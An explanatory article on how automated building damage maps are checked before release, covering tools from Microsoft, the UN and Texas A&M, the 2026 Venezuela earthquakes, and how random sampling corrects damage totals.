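Images taken from above can often show whether a bridge or a house is still standing, but the number of houses makes assessing them all difficult. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts still produce most operational damage maps by studying satellite images, which is slow, costly and hard to scale up when several disasters strike at once. Software can grade the same buildings in minutes, but someone has to decide how much of its output to check. Microsoft, the UN and Texas A&M University have used such software in real disasters, and each checks the output differently.

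### From pixels to buildings

Most systems lay building outlines over an image taken after the disaster, and usually over one taken before it. A model labels each pixel, for instance as background, intact building or damaged building. The software then combines the pixel labels inside each outline into a single label or score for the building. People check some or all of these building labels or scores before the team exports them as a map or a list.

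To turn a model's pixel labels into a map of damaged buildings, mapmakers choose how many damaged pixels a building needs to count as damaged, and this choice can change the whole map. Suppose a building's outline contains 400 pixels and the model labels 60 of them, or 15%, as damaged. The map shows the building as damaged if one damaged pixel is enough, but as intact if the threshold is 20%. Lowering the threshold flags more of the damaged buildings but also more of the intact ones.

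The damage scale also affects how many buildings are counted as damaged. Some scales include a "possibly damaged" level, which Cioppa and colleagues say reflects the analyst's uncertainty rather than the building's physical state. They cite one proposal to count such buildings as intact, which would lower the damage total.

### Rolling Fork: label a few buildings, check a sample

On 24 March 2023 a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi. A satellite photographed the town the next day, and a day later Microsoft's AI for Good lab gave the American Red Cross a damage score from 0 to 100 for each of 1,347 buildings. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) explains how the lab produced the scores.

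Models trained on past disasters often do badly on a new one, so the team tuned an existing model for this tornado alone. They labelled 153 examples in the new image: 34 patches of background, 71 undamaged buildings and 48 damaged ones. After tuning the model on these examples, they ran it over the whole scene and scored each building by the percentage of its outline that the model labelled as damaged. The workflow needed no image from before the tornado and took less than two hours.

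The team first picked 250 buildings at random and judged them from the same satellite image, separately from the training examples. They later compared the map with the Red Cross's ground assessments, 830 of which they could match to a building outline. In both checks, any damaged pixel was enough to flag a building.

| Check | What counts as damaged | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
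| 250 buildings judged from the image | Visible damage | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 830 assessments on the ground | Major damage or destroyed | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| The same 830 assessments | Destroyed only | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The share of flagged buildings that were false positives was 4% when judged from the image and 14% when judged from the ground. Different definitions of damage may explain part of the gap, because a flagged house with minor damage counts as correct in the first check and as a false positive in the second. A person looking at the same image as the model can also make the same mistake, such as taking scattered debris for a broken roof. Robinson and colleagues call image-based labels the less desirable kind of check, but they are the kind a team can finish before responders need the map.

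Microsoft has since turned this workflow into HASTE, a web platform for analysts who don't write code. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) report in *HASTE* that the platform and its predecessors have supported more than thirty disaster responses since 2023. Its newer method represents each building's appearance as a list of numbers. The analyst clicks on a few damaged and intact buildings to label them, and a simple statistical model scores all the others within seconds. In preliminary tests on past disasters, the method matched a conventional model with a twentieth of the labels.

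Such quick feedback could mislead an analyst, because people tend to correct the part of the map they are looking at, and the map may come to look right there while staying wrong elsewhere. A separate random sample guards against this. HASTE lets the analyst draw one and reports the sensitivity, the positive predictive value and a margin of error for the total number of damaged buildings. However, the analyst still judges the sample from the image. Robinson and colleagues also cite an independent study of the lab's model for the 2023 Turkey earthquake, which found that the model rarely flagged intact health facilities but often missed damaged ones.

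### DISHA: start with a general model

The UN tool described earlier is part of the DISHA (Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Action) initiative. Its general model gives analysts an initial assessment of the damage without labels from the new disaster. In the current version, analysts also get a sample of buildings for validation, and they can choose to label buildings to fine-tune the model.

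In *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response*, Bromley, Jauer and Matias describe a test of the first version of the tool on nine recent emergencies, including earthquakes, floods, cyclones and a volcanic eruption. On average, the tool let analysts cover seven times the area and produce initial findings in a sixth of the time. Accuracy reached 0.75 or more only when the analysts supplied a large, well-balanced sample of damaged and undamaged buildings. At 0.75, one building in four has the wrong label, so an analyst reviews the output before release.

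UNOSAT has since used DISHA's tool in 11 emergencies across nine countries, according to UN Global Pulse. One was the response to Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica, which involved dozens of satellite images covering 3,776 square kilometres. When UNOSAT compared the results with maps made by hand, the similarity score, r², was between 0.84 and 0.94. UN Global Pulse treats a score above 0.8 as good enough for operations.

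That score compares the density of damage across two maps, so it is a poor measure of whether they agree on individual houses. Two maps would show the same density in a neighbourhood if each marked 50 houses as damaged, even if none of the houses were the same. If r² is the square of an ordinary correlation, as the description suggests, it would also equal 1 if one map showed exactly half as much damage as the other everywhere.

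Some decisions require only the approximate density of damage across an area. A planner deciding where to send trucks can tolerate some misclassified houses if the neighbourhood total is about right, but an official deciding whether a family qualifies for repair money needs the correct result for that family's house. Debris estimates also rely on totals. After Melissa, UNDP, the UN Development Programme, estimated about 4.8 million tonnes of debris, including 2.1 million from buildings, drawing on damage data from UNOSAT and from Copernicus, the EU's mapping service. UNDP called these minimum figures and expected them to rise as people assessed the damage on the ground.

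### Texas A&M's drones: inspect every result

Drone images show far more detail than satellite images, typically 2 to 5 centimetres per pixel instead of 30 to 50. Partly for this reason, and partly because people often grade the same building differently in the two kinds of image, researchers at Texas A&M trained their own models on drone images. Manzini and colleagues divided their 21,716 labelled buildings by disaster, using 17,624 from six disasters to develop the models and 4,092 from four others to test them. The test set included a wildfire and a tornado outbreak, two types of disaster absent from the training set. This made the test demanding but also realistic, because responders would use the models on new disasters that were not in the training data.

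The best of the eight models had a macro F1 of 0.554, according to the current version of the paper, which replaces the earlier figure of 0.511. It is tempting to read this as "right about 55% of the time", but macro F1 is an average over damage levels, not over buildings. Here is one invented set of F1 scores that would produce it:

(0.90 + 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.65 + 0.37) / 5 = 0.554

If the score for undamaged buildings is 0.90 and most of the town is undamaged, most labels on the map will be correct. The errors will be concentrated among the damaged buildings, which responders care about.

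Even with the F1 score for a single damage level, a reviewer can't tell where to look for errors. An F1 of 0.45 for "major damage" could mean a positive predictive value of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Most of the flagged buildings would then be labeled correctly, and the reviewer should search for missed damage among the others. If the two values are swapped, the F1 is the same, but the reviewer should start with the flagged buildings. A reviewer needs both numbers for every level, or at least a warning about which way the model tends to err. Texas A&M's training for emergency staff covers the direction of the errors.

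The model graded 222 buildings after Hurricane Debby in August 2024 and 193 after Hurricane Helene that September. Grading all 415 took about 18 minutes of computing time. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that getting the images to the researchers took about a day each time.

At Dekle Beach, Florida, the poor connection also affected the results. The field team reduced the resolution of its image to 25.3 centimetres per pixel so that it would transmit faster. The researchers judged the model's output invalid and withheld it. When the full-resolution image arrived, the model gave 82.6% of the buildings a different label. This is the clearest case in these deployments of reviewers stopping bad output, and it depended on their knowing what kind of image the model had trained on. An emergency manager who received only a list of addresses and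 damage grades would have had no reason to doubt the results.

The three ways of checking suit very different numbers of buildings.

| | Rolling Fork | DISHA | Texas A&M drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tuned on this disaster | General, with optional tuning | Trained on past disasters |
| Main check before release | Random sample of buildings | Validation sample and analyst's review | Inspection of every result |
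| Buildings graded | 1,347 | More than 385,000 after Melissa | 415 over two hurricanes |
| Main weakness | Errors outside the sample remain | Good regional totals can hide wrong houses | Needs specialists for every map |

One person spending ten seconds on each building could inspect the 415 drone results in a little over an hour, but would need about 134 eight-hour days to inspect the Melissa buildings.

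### When the outlines don't line up

Building outlines usually come from public maps, and the positions recorded for drone images contain GPS errors, so the outlines often don't line up with the buildings in the images. If the outline of a house 10 metres square sits 3 metres too far to one side, about 30% of the pixels inside the outline show lawn, road or the house next door. The software still counts those pixels towards the house's damage grade.

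At Dekle Beach, the researchers made 13 manual adjustments to align the outlines of 46 buildings. They ran the model with the original and the corrected outlines, and 39.1% of the labels (18 of 46) differed. Misalignment could have lowered accuracy on this map by at most 39.1 percentage points, because a label that changed may have been wrong both times, or even right by luck with the misaligned outline. The paper on the model's development incorrectly describes the figure as a loss of performance of at least 39.1%.

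The test on unseen disasters gives a better idea of the usual loss. Macro F1 was 0.554 with aligned outlines and 0.524 with unaligned ones. The loss can be much larger in individual scenes. In one example from Pennsylvania, where the state used the model on images from a crewed aircraft, aligning the outlines changed six of seven labels.

HASTE handles the problem by measuring damage inside the outline and also within 10 and 20 metres of it. This catches rubble that has spilled outside the walls, but in a dense street a 20-metre margin will also include damage to neighbouring buildings. A person can easily spot misalignment when the software draws the outlines over the image, but not when the results are in a spreadsheet.

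### What responders ask for

Many responders want spreadsheets. During Debby, the researchers supplied map files that require specialised software, and one emergency operations centre had a single mapping specialist, who soon had too much to do. For Helene, the team added spreadsheets and PDF files with street addresses. DroneLife (2025) quotes Robin Murphy, one of the researchers, as saying that some agencies ask only for the spreadsheet and others only for the coloured map overlays. An agency that takes only the spreadsheet doesn't have the image it would need to check a label, so the labels have to be checked before export.

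Responders do not seem inclined to question the labels either. Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies and received only one question about how they had evaluated the model. The trainees mostly wanted to know whether the output would fit their existing procedures. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said "maybe" and one said no.

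Manzini and colleagues conclude that research scores like macro F1 don't measure what responders care about, which is making good decisions sooner. That seems right, since an average over five damage levels is of little use to someone directing a rescue. But if the people receiving a map don't ask about errors, the people sending it are almost entirely responsible for catching them. During the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene, the researchers themselves sent the maps. Manzini and colleagues say this can't continue, because researchers won't always be available.

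One approach has been to teach responders more about the errors. In September 2025, Texas A&M offered a two-hour online course that covered the system's limitations and blind spots and required participants to pass a written test (Texas A&M, 2025). By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on the system, according to Texas A&M (2026).

### CLARKE in 2026

The drone system is now called CLARKE (Computer vision and Learning for Analysis of Roads and Key Edifices) and has a more formal review procedure. On 19 May 2026, drone teams in Florida and Missouri used it in an exercise called CURSE'26. The teams flew the drones, stitched the photographs into maps and uploaded the maps. A "data manager" then ran the model, examined the results and sent them to the emergency managers. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment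 from the CURSE'26 Exercise*, note that drone teams, data managers and emergency managers usually have no direct contact with one another. The data manager in the exercise was a co-author of the paper, so a researcher was still checking the results.

CLARKE graded 320 buildings with a micro F1 of 0.834. Micro F1 equals accuracy when every building gets exactly one label, so CLARKE was right about 267 buildings. However, only 31 of the 320 had any damage, so a program that called every building undamaged would have scored about 0.90. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was a weak test of the model, yet they also describe the building assessment as mature. The exercise supports that description for the workflow, which ran smoothly in both states, but not for the grading of damage. The earlier score of 0.554 does not settle whether the grading is mature, because CLARKE now uses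 a different type of model.

Some of the errors would be easy for a reviewer to find. CLARKE failed to classify a long factory with no obvious damage, possibly because its training data contained few large buildings. It also did badly on buildings in shadow, though drone teams can reduce shadows by flying near midday. In another case, the public map had a single outline for an apartment complex, so no model could have graded its buildings separately.

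CLARKE's road assessment was much worse. It labelled 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5%. On one map it marked nearly 80% of the roads as totally damaged. Misaligned road lines led the model to grade the ground beside the road, and it mistook shadows and dark tar for damage. Manzini and colleagues judge this part of the system unfit for operational use. Texas A&M's announcement a month later still promotes the system's ability to find routes around damaged roads. A route planner that relies on these labels could send an ambulance on a long detour around a clear road.

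The exercise also exposed a conflict between speed and review. CLARKE averaged 3.5 minutes per map, but uploading the images took around an hour, even with the phone network intact. Manzini and Gottron say in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that CLARKE can run on an ordinary laptop without a connection, so a drone team could produce the damage map on the spot. But Manzini and colleagues insist that the maps need careful review by someone skilled in machine learning, and few drone teams are likely to include such a person. Manzini and colleagues also say that supplying unchecked results might expose the developers to claims of negligent misrepresentation.

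The researchers are working on automatic alignment and on having the model flag low-confidence labels. Until those work, one compromise would be to run CLARKE in the field and send a remote expert the labels with a few small image crops, which need far less bandwidth than the full map.

### Can general-purpose models do the job?

Responders can also use vision-language models, which take images and text together. They can ask one a question such as "How many houses were destroyed?" without first training a model. *DisasterInsight*, a benchmark from January 2026, found that such models were better at assessing visible damage than at counting buildings, identifying what a building was for, or writing reports supported by the evidence.

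In November, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count damaged buildings and blocked roads in pairs of satellite images, each covering about 820 metres by 820 metres. They compared the answers with those of models trained for the task, including their own system, SIREN. The table gives the average counting error per pair of images.

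| Method | Damaged buildings | Destroyed buildings | Blocked road segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| Best other trained model | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| Always answering zero | 9.3 | 3.3 | 0.73 |

Claude had no training for the task, but on questions about damaged buildings its error was about half that of a baseline that always answers zero. On questions about blocked roads, it beat every trained model except SIREN, while GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the zero baseline. Gupta and colleagues estimate that SIREN would take 1.6 minutes to answer eight questions about 100 square kilometres. The general models would be slower, with Claude taking about an hour and a half and GPT-6.1 Sol about four hours. Even four hours would be quick compared with many manual assessments.

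However, a count alone is hard to review. If a model misses three damaged houses and wrongly counts three intact ones, its total is still correct. SIREN records which buildings it selected and each step of the calculation, so a reviewer can trace a strange total to a missed building or a wrong label. Gupta and colleagues also tried asking Claude to list the qualifying buildings before counting them, which would have given a reviewer something to check, but its counts were less accurate than when it gave only a number.

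General-purpose models can also produce a proper map after further training. Dietrich, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *GeBDA*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma to write out the position and damage level of every building as text. On ordinary satellite images, its damage grades had an F1 of 0.72, close to the 0.74 of the best specialist model tested. The gap was much wider, 0.52 against 0.73, when the post-disaster image came from radar, which works through cloud. The training and test images also came from the same disasters, so this test was easier than the one Texas A&M set its drone models.

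GeBDA sometimes gave every building in an image tile the same damage level when the real damage was mixed. After a wildfire or a tornado, a whole street marked "destroyed" looks believable, so a reviewer who checks only the houses that seem out of place would accept it. The reviewer would use the same time better by checking the images of a few of the most uniform blocks.

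## What did human checking add after the 2026 Venezuela earthquakes?

Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart on the evening of 24 June 2026. By 15 July the death toll was 4,829, according to ERCC's *Venezuela* (2026), a daily map from the European Union's Emergency Response Coordination Centre. Several automated estimates of building damage appeared within days, and people checked them in two ways. Online volunteers looked at satellite images of places that software had flagged, and could only confirm or doubt those flags. Drone crews and inspectors later gathered new evidence on site, which helped raise the UN's estimate of debris by about 70%.

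### Three maps on one grid

The volunteers worked with the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a nonprofit that makes maps for aid agencies. HOT's dataset page, *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, describes three automated sources of building damage data. HOT's own system, fAIr, sorted buildings into four categories: no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. The other two sources marked each building as damaged or not. One came from Microsoft's AI for Good lab, and the other was an experimental radar map by Corey Scher of the City University of New York and Jamon Van Den Hoek of Oregon State University.

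HOT overlaid the three sources on H3, a standard grid of hexagons, and treated damage in a hexagon as more certain when more sources flagged it. The hexagons that volunteers checked cover roughly 2,100 square metres each, enough for a cluster of houses. A grid tolerates small position errors better than matching building by building, because an outline that is a few metres off usually still falls in the right hexagon. Some evidence suggests that grouping helps. Robinson and colleagues cite the independent study of Microsoft's 2023 Turkey map, which found that the map identified 43% of damaged health facilities when the study compared single sites and 71% when it grouped the predictions by area, though with more false positives. HOT likewise calls its neighbourhood layers robust and its labels for single buildings advisory.

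These are fAIr's counts as of 2 July.

| Area | Buildings | Minor | Major | Destroyed | Share flagged | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas | 157,252 | 12,074 | 1,507 | 246 | 8.8% | Radar (found no damage) |
| La Guaira | 18,430 | 2,680 | 424 | 140 | 17.6% | Microsoft, radar |
| Catia La Mar | 24,495 | 2,212 | 566 | 285 | 12.5% | Microsoft, radar |
| Caraballeda | 5,366 | 311 | 64 | 59 | 8.1% | Microsoft, radar |
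| Naiguatá | 2,438 | 413 | 90 | 16 | 21.3% | Radar |
| Morón | 12,369 | 719 | 188 | 75 | 7.9% | None listed |

fAIr flagged 22,069 of 220,350 buildings. Caracas had 63% of those flags, but combining sources couldn't confirm them because Microsoft's map didn't cover the city and the radar map showed no damage there. On the coast, where all three maps overlapped, fAIr and Microsoft both used overhead images from the companies Vantor and Planet. Their models were trained on different labels but could still make the same mistakes because of the images.

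According to a post that a HOT manager co-wrote with AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, fAIr's output reached responders within 24 hours. The damage layers that HOT published use images from 26 June or later, so responders must have had rougher output on the first day.

### Why volunteers didn't check the radar map

A radar satellite sends out pulses and records their echoes. Software compares echoes from before and after an earthquake, and an abrupt change suggests that something on the ground moved or collapsed. The Scher and Van Den Hoek estimate was among the first because radar works through cloud and covers a large region in one pass.

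HOT left the radar map out of the volunteer check because volunteers were looking at ordinary satellite photographs, which can't show a change in a radar echo. If the radar flags a building whose roof looks intact in the photograph, the building may have shifted or the flag may be a false positive, and adding more volunteers' votes can't determine which. The decision was sensible, but it meant that volunteers never tested the map behind the most widely reported damage figure.

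Radar can also miss damage. *Supporting the International Response*, an account by UN-SPIDER, the UN programme that helps responders get satellite data, mentions an analysis of central Valencia in which damage appeared low. The analysis included a warning that the way radar behaves over rubble might be hiding severe destruction.

### "Damaged" or "not sure"

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) put the fAIr and Microsoft flags into MapSwipe, a tool volunteers use to look at small pieces of imagery and record what they see. According to HOT's *Validated damage areas*, several volunteers see each hexagon and mark it "damaged" or "not sure". The verdict is "accepted" if more than half mark it "damaged", and "uncertain" otherwise.

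If five people review a hexagon, HOT accepts it as damaged when three vote for damage (60%), but it stays uncertain when only two do (40%). A two-two split among four people also leaves it uncertain, because the rule requires more than half.

Reviewers can't vote "undamaged". The "not sure" total includes everyone who didn't mark damage, so five people who clearly see intact roofs produce the same result as five people who can't see through haze. An aid agency therefore can't use the map to rule out damage in a place. HOT also can't work out how often the software was wrong, because an uncertain hexagon may or may not be a false positive.

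Volunteers also judged only whether the area had suffered any damage, so one broken roof among a dozen houses was enough for a "yes". An accepted hexagon therefore doesn't confirm fAIr's grade for a building or its count of buildings.

*Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*, from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), reports that about 600 volunteers took part over four days. The share of hexagons they accepted would show what they changed better than the number of volunteers, which measures effort. HOT's file records a verdict for each hexagon, but HOT's description of the file gives no totals.

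By 2 July, HOT listed only La Guaira as validated, with Caracas, Catia La Mar and Caraballeda in progress. Naiguatá, where fAIr had flagged the largest share of buildings, had no volunteer project yet. AWS later reported that the first batch for La Guaira, Caraballeda and Caracas was finished.

*Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026), the International Charter Space and Major Disasters page where space agencies share maps of the disaster, lists HOT's product as "AI generated, Human validated building damages". The word "validated" could mislead someone who downloads the results, because the file contains the uncertain hexagons as well as the accepted ones. A user has to filter by verdict to get only the areas where most volunteers saw damage.

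### When many people are wrong together

In its list of lessons, HOT acknowledges that "Multiple people can be wrong as well" and that decisions are easy when volunteers agree but hard when their votes conflict.

The first lesson matters because adding votes reduces errors from individual carelessness but makes errors more likely when an undamaged place looks damaged to most volunteers. If each volunteer has an 80% chance of recognising real damage, and they judge independently, a majority of five will recognise it 94% of the time. But suppose a building site looks so much like rubble that each volunteer has a 70% chance of marking it as damaged. A majority of five will then mark it as damaged 84% of the time, and a majority of fifteen will do so 95% of the time.

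HOT concludes that remote checking is useful at scale but gives an incomplete picture until combined with field data. It also recommends publishing such maps only with caveats.

### Damage that nobody flagged

Volunteers saw only the hexagons that fAIr or Microsoft had flagged, so they couldn't catch damage that both had missed. HOT could have estimated how much was missed by also showing volunteers a random sample of unflagged hexagons.

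Even that would have helped only partly in Caracas. HOT warns that much of the damage there was inside buildings or was "soft-story" damage, in which a weak lower floor fails. Volunteers checking satellite images taken from directly overhead see only the roofs, so HOT describes its Caracas layer as a screening aid.

Other places had no map to check. In *Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response*, a thread on an OpenStreetMap forum, an independent volunteer checked whether 109 places along the coast fell within any of three sets of mapped areas. Forty-two did not, mostly along the road east of Caraballeda and in the hills above La Guaira. The volunteer found four more unmapped places further west, near the epicentre, including Tucacas, where the press had reported that a five-storey building had collapsed. New satellite images soon covered 29 of the 46 places, but not the other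 17, which included Tucacas.

The test was rough because it used the centre point of each place and counted HOT's mapping area as covered, although mapping there was only known to be under way. It still found a kind of omission that MapSwipe couldn't, because it started from a list of towns instead of a list of flags.

The damage maps also depended on building outlines drawn by people. OpenStreetMap had very few outlines for some of the affected areas, and 451 volunteers drew about 53,000 in less than a week.

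### The radar estimate in the news

Scher and Van Den Hoek estimated that about 58,870 buildings were "likely damaged or destroyed". The Free Press Journal reported that they called this a preliminary assessment of surface change consistent with damage, said nobody had verified it on the ground, and advised treating it only as an indicator. NASA released the figure, and most news reports credited it to NASA.

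Some outlets presented the damage estimate as uncertain. CNN Chile's *Unos 59.000 edificios resultaron afectados por los terremotos en Venezuela* (2026), a story from the EFE news agency, quoted NASA's warning that the product had not been validated. CBS News' *Race to find Venezuela earthquake survivors* (2026) reported that the earthquakes "may have" damaged or destroyed 58,000 buildings.

Other outlets stated the estimate more firmly. The summary under the headline of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Venezuelans search more earthquake ruins as aftershock rattles rescuers in disaster zone* (2026) said that a NASA assessment "shows" more than 58,000 damaged or destroyed buildings. The next day, Libertad Digital's *La NASA estima en casi 59.000 los edificios destruidos en Venezuela* (2026) dropped "damaged" from its headline and counted all the buildings as destroyed. By 6 July, Global Voices'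 *Citizens lead relief efforts after major twin quakes in Venezuela* (2026) reported that "at least 58,000 buildings suffered significant damage", which presented an unverified estimate as a minimum even though it could have been too high or too low.

The Inquirer and The Free Press Journal printed the government's much lower count of 855 damaged buildings beside the radar figure, so readers could at least see that the difference needed explaining. Emergency planners could see a similar contrast on ERCC's map of 2 July. It coloured each parish by an estimated number of damaged buildings, credited to NASA and the EU's research centre, and listed 1,520 destroyed or unsafe buildings on the same page. The 16 July edition showed ground movement and landslides instead.

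### Why the counts differ

The published figures range from 855 to 58,870, but they count different things in different places.

| Source | Area | What it counts | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Whole affected region | Surface change consistent with damage | About 58,870 |
| HOT's fAIr | Six areas | Minor damage or worse | 22,069 |
| HOT's fAIr | Six areas | Major damage or destroyed | 3,660 |
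| Microsoft | 210 km² of the La Guaira coast | Damage visible from above | 8,400 |
| Copernicus | Selected areas | Damage found by emergency mappers | More than 3,000 |
| Government, 29 June | Not stated | Damaged, including 189 total collapses | 855 |
| ERCC, 2 July | Not stated | Destroyed or unsafe | 1,520 |

Much of the gap at the top of the table comes from the difference in the area each map covered. UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) counts 1.7 million structures in the affected area. If the radar map covered roughly the same area, it flagged about 3.5% of them. Robinson and colleagues report that Microsoft's map covered about 72,000 buildings, of which cloud hid 3,000, and flagged 12% of the rest. The radar total is seven times Microsoft's, but it may be a much smaller share of the buildings covered.

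The definition of damage matters as much. Five in six of fAIr's flags were for minor damage, so excluding them cuts its total from 22,069 to 3,660. That is close to the Copernicus figure in ESA's *How Sentinel-1 measured movement of Venezuela quakes* (2026), but the two figures cover different areas, so the similarity proves little.

Copernicus mappers identified 890 affected structures in one section of Caraballeda, according to EU Space's *Two earthquakes leave severe damage across northern Venezuela* (2026), while fAIr flagged 434 in its Caraballeda area. This comparison suggests that fAIr may have missed a good deal of the damage there, although the boundaries may differ and Copernicus also uses a "possibly damaged" category.

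The damage estimates for the capital are even harder to reconcile. Radar detected no damage in HOT's Caracas area, while fAIr flagged 8.8% of the buildings there. A Wuhan University map described by UN-SPIDER classed 26% of buildings in the Capital District as damaged (2,194 of 8,505), but it covered far fewer buildings, perhaps in a badly hit part of the city. UNOSAT's only analysis at the time of the forum check was near Caracas, so it couldn't help settle the figures for the coast.

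The official counts are probably low for a different reason, because in the first week they could include only buildings that someone had reached or reported. They also varied, and the Pan American Health Organization's *Situation Report No.3* (2026) gave more than 2,500 damaged structures. None of these figures comes with a count of buildings that inspectors found sound, so they can't show what share of the machine's flags were right.

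In *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026), ACAPS, a group that analyses humanitarian crises, advised readers to treat the satellite figures as a range and said that confidence is higher where sources agree. Using a range is better than picking one number, but it makes sense only when the estimates measure the same thing. Planners would do better to choose the figure whose area and definition fit their decision. Someone ordering tents, for example, needs to know how many homes are unusable, and a count of all surface changes is a poor guide to that.

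Cost estimates also varied widely. UNDP's first estimate, on 26 June, was US$6.7 billion in direct physical damage. PreventionWeb's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE)* gives a later estimate of US$19.6 billion, more than 73% of it for buildings.

### From 1.2 to 2.1 million tonnes of debris

The clearest correction was to the estimate of debris. On 29 June, UNDP (2026) estimated that the earthquakes had left 1.2 million tonnes of debris in the hardest-hit parts of La Guaira state. Its rapid assessment tool, RAPIDA, combined satellite images, automated damage assessments, building outlines and heights, and advice from local engineers. UNDP said the figure was preliminary and would change as field assessments came in.

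On 24 July, UNDP (2026) announced a new estimate of 2.1 million tonnes. It later attributed the change to higher-resolution images and field validation that became available by mid-July. Il Sole 24 Ore's *South America* reports that the government and UNDP had used drone and helicopter surveys and ground inspections. UNDP doesn't say how much each of these contributed.

| | 29 June | July revision | Increase |
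|---|---|---|---|
| Building debris, tonnes | 915,000 | 1,529,000 | 67% |
| Household belongings, tonnes | 332,000 | 577,000 | 74% |
| Total, tonnes | 1,247,000 | 2,106,000 | 69% |

Both parts grew by a similar proportion. This would happen if the new evidence mainly added more or larger damaged buildings, and the weight of belongings rose with them. Tall buildings have a large effect on such a total. A ten-storey block with 400 square metres on each floor has as much floor space as 50 houses of 80 square metres, and soft-storey damage to it might not be visible from above.

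Some of the increase could also come from covering a larger area. The first estimate covered only La Guaira, and the minister who announced the breakdown didn't say whether the new one covered that state or the whole country. The difference of about 860,000 tonnes may therefore not all be error in the first estimate. It is still large for anyone planning the clearance, at about 43,000 loads for a 20-tonne truck.

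Unlike the MapSwipe vote, this check could find damage that the satellite images had hidden, because drones and inspectors supplied new views of the buildings. It could therefore raise the total as well as lower it. But according to UNDP, the drone missions began in early July over the priority areas that RAPIDA had identified. If RAPIDA had wrongly rated a neighbourhood as lightly damaged, a drone was less likely to fly over it and reveal the mistake.

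## How far can a checked sample correct a large automated count?

A few hundred checks can correct a count of thousands of buildings if the checkers choose the buildings at random and judge them correctly. The Venezuelan drone missions started with the areas the software had prioritized, but a random sample can also show how much damage the software missed elsewhere. Sampling corrects the total but leaves most individual mistakes in place.

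### Correcting records and correcting totals

Suppose software examines 10,000 buildings after an earthquake and flags 1,000 of them as damaged. Reviewers have time to check 500. They pick 200 at random from the flagged buildings and find that 140 are damaged. They pick the other 300 at random from the 9,000 unflagged buildings and find that six are damaged.

Checking a sample corrects few of the individual records. The reviewers clear 60 buildings that the software wrongly flagged and add six that it missed, a total of 66 corrections. If error rates are the same among the unchecked buildings, about 240 of the 800 flagged ones are intact and about 174 of the 8,700 unflagged ones are damaged. More than 400 records are therefore still wrong, and the reviewers don't know which ones.

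The same 500 checks do much more for the total:

- Flagged buildings: 140 / 200 = 70% damaged, and 70% of 1,000 is 700.
- Unflagged buildings: 6 / 300 = 2% damaged, and 2% of 9,000 is 180.
- Corrected total: 700 + 180 = 880.

The software's count of 1,000 was about 120 too high because it included 300 false positives and missed 180 true cases. The corrected count of 880 is accurate enough for ordering tarpaulins, but not for deciding one family's claim.

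If the reviewers had checked only the buildings the software flagged, as the MapSwipe volunteers did in Venezuela, they would have estimated about 700 no matter how many they checked, because the missing 180 are among the 9,000 buildings the software didn't flag. Misses can also follow a pattern. Robinson and colleagues explain that Microsoft's map of the 2023 Turkey earthquake didn't attribute rubble to a building if it had fallen outside the building's outline, so the software could classify some collapsed buildings as intact.

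### Where the uncertainty comes from

Another random sample would give a slightly different total. The table shows how to work out the likely range.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings (*N*) | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Checked (*n*) | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Share damaged (*p*) | 0.70 | 0.02 | |
| Estimated damaged (*N* × *p*) | 700 | 180 | 880 |
| Variance (*N*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) | 1,050 | 5,292 | 6,342 |

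The square root of 6,342 is about 80, and 1.96 times that is 156. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 725 to 1,035.

The unflagged group contributes 83% of the variance, even though damage is rare there and the reviewers checked more buildings there. Each unflagged building in the sample represents 30 buildings (9,000 / 300), while each flagged one represents only five. If the reviewers had found seven damaged buildings among the 300 instead of six, the estimated total would have risen by 30.

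Extra checks of unflagged buildings would improve the total far more than extra checks of flagged ones. Checking 300 more flagged buildings would reduce the margin of error from 156 to 148, while checking 300 more unflagged buildings would reduce it to 119. Reviewers may find checking unflagged buildings tedious, since 98 in every 100 will be fine.

Statisticians call the groups strata, and the method works for any number of them. They could be neighbourhoods, or types of building, or the software's damage grades:

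total = *N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂ + …

margin = 1.96 × √[ *N*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *N*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ + … ]

If the reviewers check a large share of a group, they can multiply its variance by (1 − *n*/*N*), because fewer items remain unchecked. In the example, this reduces the margin to 151.

The simple margin formula is unreliable when it depends on very few cases, as it does here with six. Wilson's interval, a method designed for small counts, gives a range of about 760 to 1,095 when calculated for each group and then combined, which allows for more missed damage. If the reviewers had found no damage among the 300, the simple formula would give an estimate of zero missed buildings with no uncertainty, even though up to about 90 would still be plausible.

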